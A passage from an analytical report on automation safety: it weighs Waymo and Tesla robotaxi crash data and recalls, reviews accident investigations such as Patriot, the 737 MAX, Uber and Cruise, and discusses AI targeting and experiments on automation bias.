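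Waymo tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the simulation only included situations in which people had failed, so it can't be used to find crashes that the software would cause and a person wouldn't.

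### Objections to the comparison

**Freeways.** Excluding freeways for both Waymo and human drivers keeps the comparison fair, but the results then don't apply to freeways, where 22% of the human drivers' police-reported crashes happened. Some mismatch remains on ordinary roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes (48%) were on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. None of Waymo's were on roads with a limit above 45 mph, compared with 20% of the human drivers'. This suggests that the taxis kept to slower streets, where crashes are less likely to be fatal, but confirming it would require data on human mileage by speed limit, which nobody has. Waymo also had a larger share of its crashes in the dark (41%, compared with 27% for people). If that means the taxis drive more at night, when crash rates are generally higher, the comparison makes people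 look safer than they would under the same conditions.

A driverless taxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymo cars were empty, and 25 of those 31 crashes damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes of occupied cars. If the empty cars' crashes had hurt people as often as the others did, about 29 crashes would have caused a known or possible injury, instead of 21. The reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 81%. Empty cars can't explain the drop in airbag deployments, because a Waymo car's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

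Waymo pays the researchers behind its own studies and benefits from good results. IIHS is independent, and insurers lose money if they underestimate crashes, but Teoh and colleagues still had to use Waymo's mileage. Waymo's crash rate would match that of human drivers only if it had driven about 16 million miles instead of the 50 million it claimed, and an exaggeration that large would be hard to hide. The company publishes its crash list and mileage by area so others can check them. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo quotes, thinks the consistency across cities strengthens the conclusions.

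Both benchmarks include drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. That is appropriate for estimating what would happen if robotaxis replaced a random sample of human driving, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver needs a different comparison. Fortune (2026) quoted David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who argued that "we don't yet know" whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. He wrote this before the IIHS study appeared, but the study doesn't fully settle the question. Waymo agrees that no public data on taxi or ride-hailing drivers would allow a comparison across a wide range of crashes. Nobody knows how many miles people drive while drunk, either.

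Drunk drivers alone are unlikely to explain Waymo's lower crash rate. Even on the generous assumption that impaired drivers accounted for half of all reported human crashes and drove no miles, the benchmark for everyone else would be 2.03 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's 1.28 would still be 37% lower. Newer cars don't appear to explain much of the gap either. In a comparison Waymo made with the insurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. These results leave little doubt that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver on city streets. They probably crash less often than a good driver too, but by a smaller and unknown margin.

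### Tesla's zero

In October 2026, Tesla published a safety report on its own robotaxis, whose main figures appear in TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*. Tesla reported that the cars drove 3.1 million miles without a human driver between 22 January and 18 October, with no injuries, airbag deployments, or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimated that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 airbag deployments, and slightly more than 0.5 collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over the same distance.

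If Tesla's benchmark is right, its record of zero injury crashes is impressive, because a fleet with the human injury rate would match it only about once in 9,000 times (e^−9.1). By the rule of three, the cars' true rate is at most 33% of the human rate (3/9.1), with about 95% confidence. The airbag result is weaker, because a fleet with the human rate would have a 1.7% chance of a zero. The pedestrian result is almost no evidence either way, because human drivers would also have had a clean record about 60% of the time.

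The argument depends entirely on the 9.1 figure, which implies 2.9 injury crashes per million miles. That is twice the police-reported rate of 1.42 that Teoh and colleagues found for people in the Austin area, where Tesla drove about two-thirds of its miles. The IIHS rate is low because it leaves out unreported injuries. But AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* reports that Tesla limits its commercial driverless service to low-speed streets and parking lots within a set area. None of Tesla's 43 robotaxi crash reports involved a highway, and the median speed before the crash was 1 mph. People driving only on those streets might injure someone much less often than the average Austin driver. The last row of this table assumes half as often, only for illustration.

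| Benchmark | Injury crashes expected in 3.11 million miles | Chance of none at the human rate | Upper bound on Tesla's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's estimate | 9.1 | 0.01% | 33% of the human rate |
| IIHS rate for Austin | 4.4 | 1.2% | 68% |
| Half the IIHS rate | 2.2 | 11% | 136% |

On the last benchmark, Tesla's cars could be a third more dangerous than people and still have this record.

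The excluded miles are a bigger problem. AutoGuide notes that the 3.11 million miles leave out driving with a safety monitor on board and test cars with human drivers. In September 2026 alone, two test cars with the driver-assistance system switched on had crashes that caused injuries, and one of the crashes put someone in hospital. Leaving these miles out is reasonable in a report on driverless operation, since a human can prevent some crashes and cause others. But Tesla decides when and where a car is ready to drive without a monitor, so if it starts with the easiest streets, the driverless miles will be the safest ones.

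Tesla's earlier record, with human monitors in the cars, was worse. Jacobs's *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* counts nine crashes in about 500,000 miles in Austin between July and November 2025, one of which caused a minor injury. Jacobs compares this with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers. This overstates Tesla's relative crash rate, because it compares Tesla crashes of any severity with only police-reported human ones and appears to count human crashes instead of crashed vehicles. Waymo is a better comparison because it must report minor incidents too. Tesla had 18 crashes per million miles, more than twice Waymo's rate of about 7, even with someone on board to intervene. Tesla redacted much of its crash reports, so outsiders can't tell how many of the nine crashes were its cars' fault.

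Most of Tesla's driverless mileage is very recent. The total was only a little over 380,000 miles in July 2026, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, so nearly 90% of the 3.11 million came later. Only 113,000 miles were in the rain, and even at Tesla's own benchmark rate, only a third of an injury crash would be expected over that distance. In December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this might include supervised driving. The claim can't strengthen the safety record until Tesla explains which miles it counted and what happened during them.

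### School buses

American drivers must normally stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do this. The school district in Austin recorded 19 violations and public schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

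NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, and in December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles. The recall was a software update, which Waymo had finished installing by 17 November. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. Most of the reported violations had happened after 17 November 2025, as The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* notes.

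Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is some evidence that later changes worked, but it doesn't measure the error rate. A violation can be cited only if someone sees it or a camera records it, and schools were closed for part of that time.

Some mistakes by driverless cars involve human error as well as software. Waymo's cars can request information from a remote worker in confusing situations, and in one reported case a worker mistakenly gave the confirmation that let a car continue past a school bus. The company's crash record therefore reflects the performance of both its cars and these workers, who can help the cars avoid mistakes but can also make their own.

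### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. By the following spring, its cars were driving into construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in May a taxi carrying a couple drove past construction signs and lights while police chased it. Waymo paused its freeway rides, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars because the software had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California.

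The problem came back after the rides resumed. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles deliberately slowing traffic, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had made corrections. Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides in other states the same day.

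*Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of Waymo's recall filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports that eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then restricted where its cars could go, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November. According to the filing, a car could continue at high speed after entering a closed lane. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or injury.

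Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over cars that mishandle police hand signals. Each covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In the hand-signal case, a car correctly stopped for an officer in May, but passing traffic then blocked its view of him. When the traffic cleared, the car drove on without his permission and hit another vehicle. The software could recognise a stop signal but didn't reliably retain it. Waymo had finished updating the cars for the hand-signal fault by 6 November, but was still working on a permanent fix for the closed-lane fault, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

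### How a safe average and a repeated fault can both be true

Part of the explanation is that Waymo's crash comparisons cover only surface streets, so they exclude the freeway incidents. An 82% reduction in crashes on surface streets doesn't show how safe the cars are on freeways. The school-bus violations happened on surface streets, but a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone isn't counted as a crash.

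Even if the fault eventually injured a child, the average would hardly change. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, about what Waymo drove in mid-2026. The other numbers here are invented. The cars meet a stopped school bus once every 20,000 miles, or 200 times a week, and wrongly pass one bus in 50, or four a week. If one violation in 1,000 seriously injures a child, such an injury will happen about once every five years.

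In five years the fleet would drive about a billion miles. Based on Waymo's figures, human drivers would have about 210 crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance, and the taxis would have about 11. One more such crash by the taxis would reduce their advantage from about 95% to 94%. Someone looking only at the crash rate would therefore miss the fault, even though a parent at the bus stop would see it repeatedly.

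Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, so 25 violations don't show that the taxis are worse unless the taxis' rate per bus encountered is higher than the human rate. But the taxis' violations are a common-cause failure, so the whole fleet can keep making them until an update works. If the fleet in the example grew tenfold without a fix, the expected time until a child is injured would fall from five years to six months, even though the injury rate per mile stayed the same.

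Shared software should at least make the fault easier to remove, since one update can reach every car within days, but Waymo's updates for school buses and construction zones show that the first attempt doesn't always work. Such a repair is quick to test, unlike a fall in the death rate. If the cars had been passing one bus in 50, by the rule of three, 150 varied encounters without a violation would be enough to show that the rate had fallen. Waymo could run these tests on a closed track with a bus and a dummy before sending the update to cars that carry passengers past schools.

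## Accident investigations: how automated systems have failed and when they saved lives

Crash rates can show that a fleet is safer than human drivers, but explaining why a particular car drove past a school bus takes an investigation. Investigators reconstruct a single event from recorders, wreckage, software logs and interviews, often to a fraction of a second. They can show how a sensor reading, a rule in a program and a gap in someone's training combined to kill a person, and which changes would have prevented it. Because they study the flight that crashed and not the thousands of similar flights that landed, they can't determine how often this happens or whether people would do better than the machine over many flights.

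Some of the systems below are conventional automation, with hand-written rules, and others include learned AI.

### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

The computer in Patriot, an American air-defence system, used conventional automated rules to classify the objects its radar tracked. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry, describes what happened. As the Tornado began to descend, its flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Engineers had made the criteria broad enough to cover such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The crew's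 display showed a missile heading straight for them.

The Patriot crew then sent a radio query that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The Patriot crew had no codes for a second, simpler kind of query. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they also lacked information about the wider airspace that might have made them doubt the computer. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

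The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report, gives the decision time as less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but even a minute is short when nearly all the evidence comes from the system that made the mistake.

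On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the computer had classified as a ballistic missile. The pilot died.

Neither investigation of the Tornado's loss blamed a careless crew. American investigators concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Hawley traces the problem much further back. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training never covered this, and the organisation's culture emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers in charge of firing had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some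 of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had weakened.

Patriot's error rate depends on whether it is measured per engagement or per flight. American Patriot units fired at 11 targets, and two of them (18%) were friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, so Patriot shot down about one flight in 20,000. The per-flight rate matters to a pilot deciding whether to fly, but a crew deciding whether to fire needs to know how often a "missile" on the display really is one.

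The Patriot air-defence system's alarms can be wrong far more often than its accuracy suggests, because there were over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile it engaged. Suppose the computer recognised all nine of those missiles and misclassified only one friendly flight in 10,000. It would raise nine correct alarms and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong.

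Waiting longer to fire also has risks. In 1991, a software problem stopped a Patriot battery from tracking an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans, according to an official report quoted by The Register (2004). Patriot later engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control and better training, displays and identification equipment. But when the Army later tested updated software, Hawley found that friendly-fire errors were still "all-too-frequent".

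### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months because a conventional program acted on false sensor readings. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. Each aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators concluded that a repair shop had miscalibrated it. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS moved part of the tail to lower the nose. The captain corrected this with a switch on his control column, but seconds later MCAS lowered the nose again. This happened more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the sea.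 All 189 people on board died.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within about three seconds. But the false reading also set off a stall warning and made the speed and altitude displays disagree, so the pilots had to sort out several apparent emergencies at once. They had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manual.

After the first crash, Boeing told airlines how to switch off the motor that MCAS used. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did so when a sensor on their plane failed. That left them with a hand wheel, which they couldn't turn against the force of the air at high speed. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault for the bad reading, but American and French investigators thought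 a bird had probably hit the sensor.

The dispute matters little for the design of MCAS, because sensors fail for many reasons. Boeing's revised version compares both sensors and shuts off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle gets too steep, and its strength is limited so that the pilots can always counter it by pulling back. Engineers could make these changes directly because the original rules were hand-written.

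### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car. Self-driving software usually combines learned object recognition with hand-written rules, and the rules were crucial in this crash.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct what the software did. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

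| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, but not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
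| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, so her past positions would have shown where she was going. But the software discarded an object's history whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept treating her as newly detected. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

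The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then did nothing for a second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began. After the delay, if hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software was designed to brake only gently, even though braking hard would make the impact less severe. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

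The effect of that second can be estimated. The car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second (43 mph) and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had immediately braked at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared, its speed at impact would have been

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second

or about 18 mph, instead of the actual 39 mph. This is the most that braking within that limit could have achieved, because brakes take time to reach full force and Uber also restricted how quickly the force could build up. Reacting several seconds earlier, when the sensors first detected Herzberg, would have helped much more.

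The operator was supposed to step in if the automated system failed, but she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down again six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including weak supervision of operators, as well as Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax oversight. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019).

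Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Across all its test sites, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode over the previous 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Anyone who looked only at this record might have concluded that other drivers were the main danger.

### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

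Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine the company's response. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), safety engineer Philip Koopman combines the two reports into one timeline and shows that problems began before the Nissan hit the woman. She first crossed the Cruise car's lane, and the car sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds she was there. A machine-learning model had predicted that she would leave the lane in time. She did, but traffic then trapped her in the Nissan's lane. The Cruise car's software predicted that her path and the Nissan's would cross, but it didn't account for a possible collision between them.

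After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car's software tracked her only intermittently. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting her by braking at that moment, but it sent its first braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

The software then made its worst error by classifying the collision as a side impact, when the car had run the woman over with its front wheel. The car therefore began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after stopping, a manoeuvre meant to get a car out of traffic after a minor crash. Exponent also found errors in the software's estimates of where the woman and the car were, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. A camera on the car's left side showed her legs throughout. The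 car stopped only because the software treated a wheel slipping against her body as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. Exponent found no broken hardware or software, and acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have realised they had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

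Exponent is less consistent in how it compares the car with human drivers. Koopman points out that Exponent judges the car by a superhuman standard when the car speeds up towards a pedestrian, but by an ordinary driver's standard when it brakes late. He also advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, since the company commissioned them.

Cruise's conduct shows how much the public record depends on what a company discloses. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew the car had dragged the woman, according to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Staff tried to play regulators a video of the whole event, but the internet connection was poor in several meetings, and they didn't explain what had happened after the car first stopped. They showed journalists a video that ended before the car hit the woman.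 California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

The report also repeats Cruise's claim that this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. Even if the claim is true, one injury is too few to calculate a reliable rate. The reconstruction is still useful because a company can fix the pullover rule without knowing how often it would cause harm.

### When people should have trusted the machine

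The collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, suggests that people should not have the final say, although all four failures might suggest that they should. On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were flying towards each other at the same height. Both carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), a conventional program that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and gives the crews compatible instructions, such as telling one to climb and the other to descend.

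An air traffic controller in Zurich, working alone at two screens during maintenance on his equipment, noticed the danger late. German investigators established that he told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller. He repeated his instruction because he didn't know it conflicted with TCAS, which doesn't send its instructions to controllers. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

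If the Tupolev's crew had followed TCAS, the aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other. But the investigators found that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the Tupolev's manual put the controller's instructions first. After the accident, the rules made clear that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the recommendation to give Patriot crews more control, because the two systems had different information. TCAS on each aircraft received the other's altitude directly, so it had better data than the controller. Patriot had to classify objects by how they flew, and some of the evidence that could have corrected a mistake was available only outside the system. Whether people should be able to overrule a machine depends on which is more likely to be right when they disagree,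 and a single accident isn't enough evidence to judge that.

A machine can also save someone who is unable to act. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented or distracted, or because a hard turn drains blood from the brain and they pass out. In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. This system, which is also conventional automation, continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

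In 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor was still shouting over the radio for him to recover when the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it up. By 2019, the system's developers credited it with saving seven aircraft and eight pilots, and the count has risen since. Engineers can use recorded flight data to check whether an aircraft was about to hit the ground, but they still have to judge whether the pilot would have recovered in time.

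The designers of the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment, by which time a pilot in control would normally have pulled up. Pilots would probably have switched off a system that interrupted low flying with false alarms. Uber also worried about false alarms in its self-driving software, but it had the software delay braking in the hope that a person would act. The F-16's system takes over when the pilot hasn't acted. Its task is also easier, because mountains don't move and the system doesn't have to identify them.

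### AI and the selection of people to attack

Military targeting lacks most of what makes these investigations possible. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His account relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender learned from data on known militants and scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants.

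According to these officers, the army manually checked a sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that about 90% were linked to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It then allowed officers to use the program's lists widely. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently check that each target is allowed under international law and the army's rules. However, an Israeli intelligence officer had described a machine-learning tool that found unknown militants by their similarity to known ones at a 2023 conference in Tel Aviv. The talk is strong evidence that such tools exist, but it doesn't confirm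 the officers' claims about Lavender's accuracy or how carefully people checked its results.

If the reported figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people (10% of 37,000). That isn't a count of people killed by mistake, because the army didn't attack everyone on the list. The 10% is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, not a sensitivity or a specificity, and it would change with the cut-off score. Abraham's sources said that the army sometimes lowered the cut-off to get more targets, which would normally have raised the share of errors above that in the sample.

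How the checkers identified militants is a bigger problem than the size of the sample. With 300 people, the margin of error would be only about three percentage points. But if the checkers relied on the same phone records and informants as the program, they would have repeated some of its mistakes. They also had to decide whether a police officer or civil defence worker employed by the Hamas government counted. No one outside the army can repeat the check without the list, the evidence and their definition of a militant, all of which are secret.

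Later events don't reliably show whether a target was correctly identified either. A strike may kill the people who could have shown that the army was wrong, and an army may classify a dead man as a militant on the same evidence that made him a target. The 10% figure also leaves out other errors, such as bombing a home after the target has left or hitting the wrong person because he has borrowed the target's phone, as well as the deaths of relatives and neighbours in attacks on correctly identified militants. Nobody has published a comparable error rate for analysts working without the program, so there is no human benchmark.

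Reporting in 2025 revealed more about how Israel used AI than about how often the AI was wrong. In February, the Associated Press reported that the army's use of commercial AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen steeply after the Hamas attack of October 2023. An intelligence officer told its reporters about targeting mistakes caused by faulty machine translation of Arabic. In May, Microsoft confirmed that it had supplied the army with AI and cloud services. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had used them to harm people in Gaza. But it acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers, which means it couldn't measure the error rate there either.

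### What the cases have in common

In most of these failures, the system did what it was designed to do. Patriot applied its criteria, MCAS followed its rules, and no broken sensor or computer caused the Uber and Cruise crashes. A test that only checks whether a system meets its specification would have passed much of this behaviour. The designers had not accounted for situations such as a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder, a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, or a person under the car.

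Designers also relied on people to catch the machine's errors without giving them enough time or information. The Patriot crew saw an aircraft displayed as a missile, the Lion Air pilots didn't know which program they were counteracting, and Uber's software sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact. The Uber operator was also distracted, and laboratory experiments show that people find it hard to keep watching a machine that rarely fails.

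None of these failures required learned AI. The deadliest in this section, the two 737 MAX crashes, came from a short set of hand-written rules. Even in Tempe and San Francisco, the harm also depended on ordinary design decisions about when to brake or pull over.

These cases give a distorted picture of how well automation works, because governments investigate disasters thoroughly and mostly ignore accidents that didn't happen. Suppose a system prevents 50 fatal crashes and causes two. Investigators will write long reports on the two it caused, but the journeys on which it prevented a crash will look ordinary. Successful TCAS warnings are easy to miss for this reason, since both aircraft go on to land normally. The F-16 saves are an exception because the system records when it takes over, though the developers who count those saves have a reason to publicise them.

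Accident records also miss cases where people prevented a crash. The night before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft flew from Bali to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor, and MCAS repeatedly pushed its nose down. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit, and the crew switched off the motor MCAS was using to do this and landed safely. They reported some of the warnings but not that they had needed to switch off the motor, and the airline cleared the aircraft to fly again in the morning.

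## Experiments on people who supervise or follow machine advice

The usual safeguard against a machine's mistakes is a person who checks its work. Doctors sign off on what a program drafts, test drivers watch the road while software steers, and the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight of high-risk systems. This works only if the person notices the mistakes and knows better than the machine in those cases. The Tempe crash showed that a supervisor can fail. Experiments can measure how often supervisors fail, because researchers decide when the machine will be wrong.

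Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine didn't flag it, as when a radiologist misses a tumour the program didn't mark. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a display falsely shows a fire.

### Why watching is harder than doing

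Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both kinds of error in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students using a simple computer flight simulator had to watch several gauges and respond when a reading went out of range. Half had only the gauges, which were always right. The others also had an automated aid that announced out-of-range readings and told them what to do, and it was nearly always right.

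When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. These results show that people who can do a task almost perfectly on their own may stop doing it properly once a machine helps. The participants weren't pilots, and the figures cover only the occasions when the aid failed, so they don't show whether it did more harm than good overall.

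Professionals behave similarly. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a paper on automation bias in nuclear regulation, describes pilots who shut down an engine in a simulator because of a false automated alert, though they had said they wouldn't. Adding colleagues may not help, since teams in another experiment were no better than individuals at spotting problems the automation had failed to flag.

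The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But even motivated people can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and machines tend to fail in unusual conditions, when the operator needs more skill than normal.

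A more reliable machine can make the supervisor's job harder. Suppose a test driver covers 100 miles a day. If the car makes a serious mistake every ten miles, she has to intervene about ten times a day and will stay alert. If it makes one every 10,000 miles, she may wait more than three months before she has to intervene, and then have one second to react.

### Wrong advice in medicine

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the researchers had written themselves but presented as the output of a new AI product. They made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

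| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got most of these cases wrong. The comparison doesn't include radiologists working without suggestions, so it doesn't show how much bad advice lowered accuracy and how much good advice raised it. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, which is unrealistic for a product a hospital would buy. If only 3% were wrong and the very experienced radiologists reacted in the same way, their overall accuracy would be 81.2%, about one percentage point below their accuracy with correct suggestions. But if Bainbridge is right, people will check less when errors are rarer, so the radiologists might react differently.

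In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans both with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to aneurysms (bulges in an artery) that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the false marks, but in only seven with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 readings either way. Thirty readings per group is a small sample, but an expert may find it easier to dismiss a mark on one visible spot than a verdict on a whole mammogram.

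Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested how 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reacted to good and bad AI predictions, in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), each participant reviewed ten patients and rated their concern about each from 0 to 10. In some cases they worked alone, and in others they saw an AI program's estimate of the chance of an emergency, notes highlighting the relevant data, or both. Participants did well if they rated the emergencies high and the other patients low.

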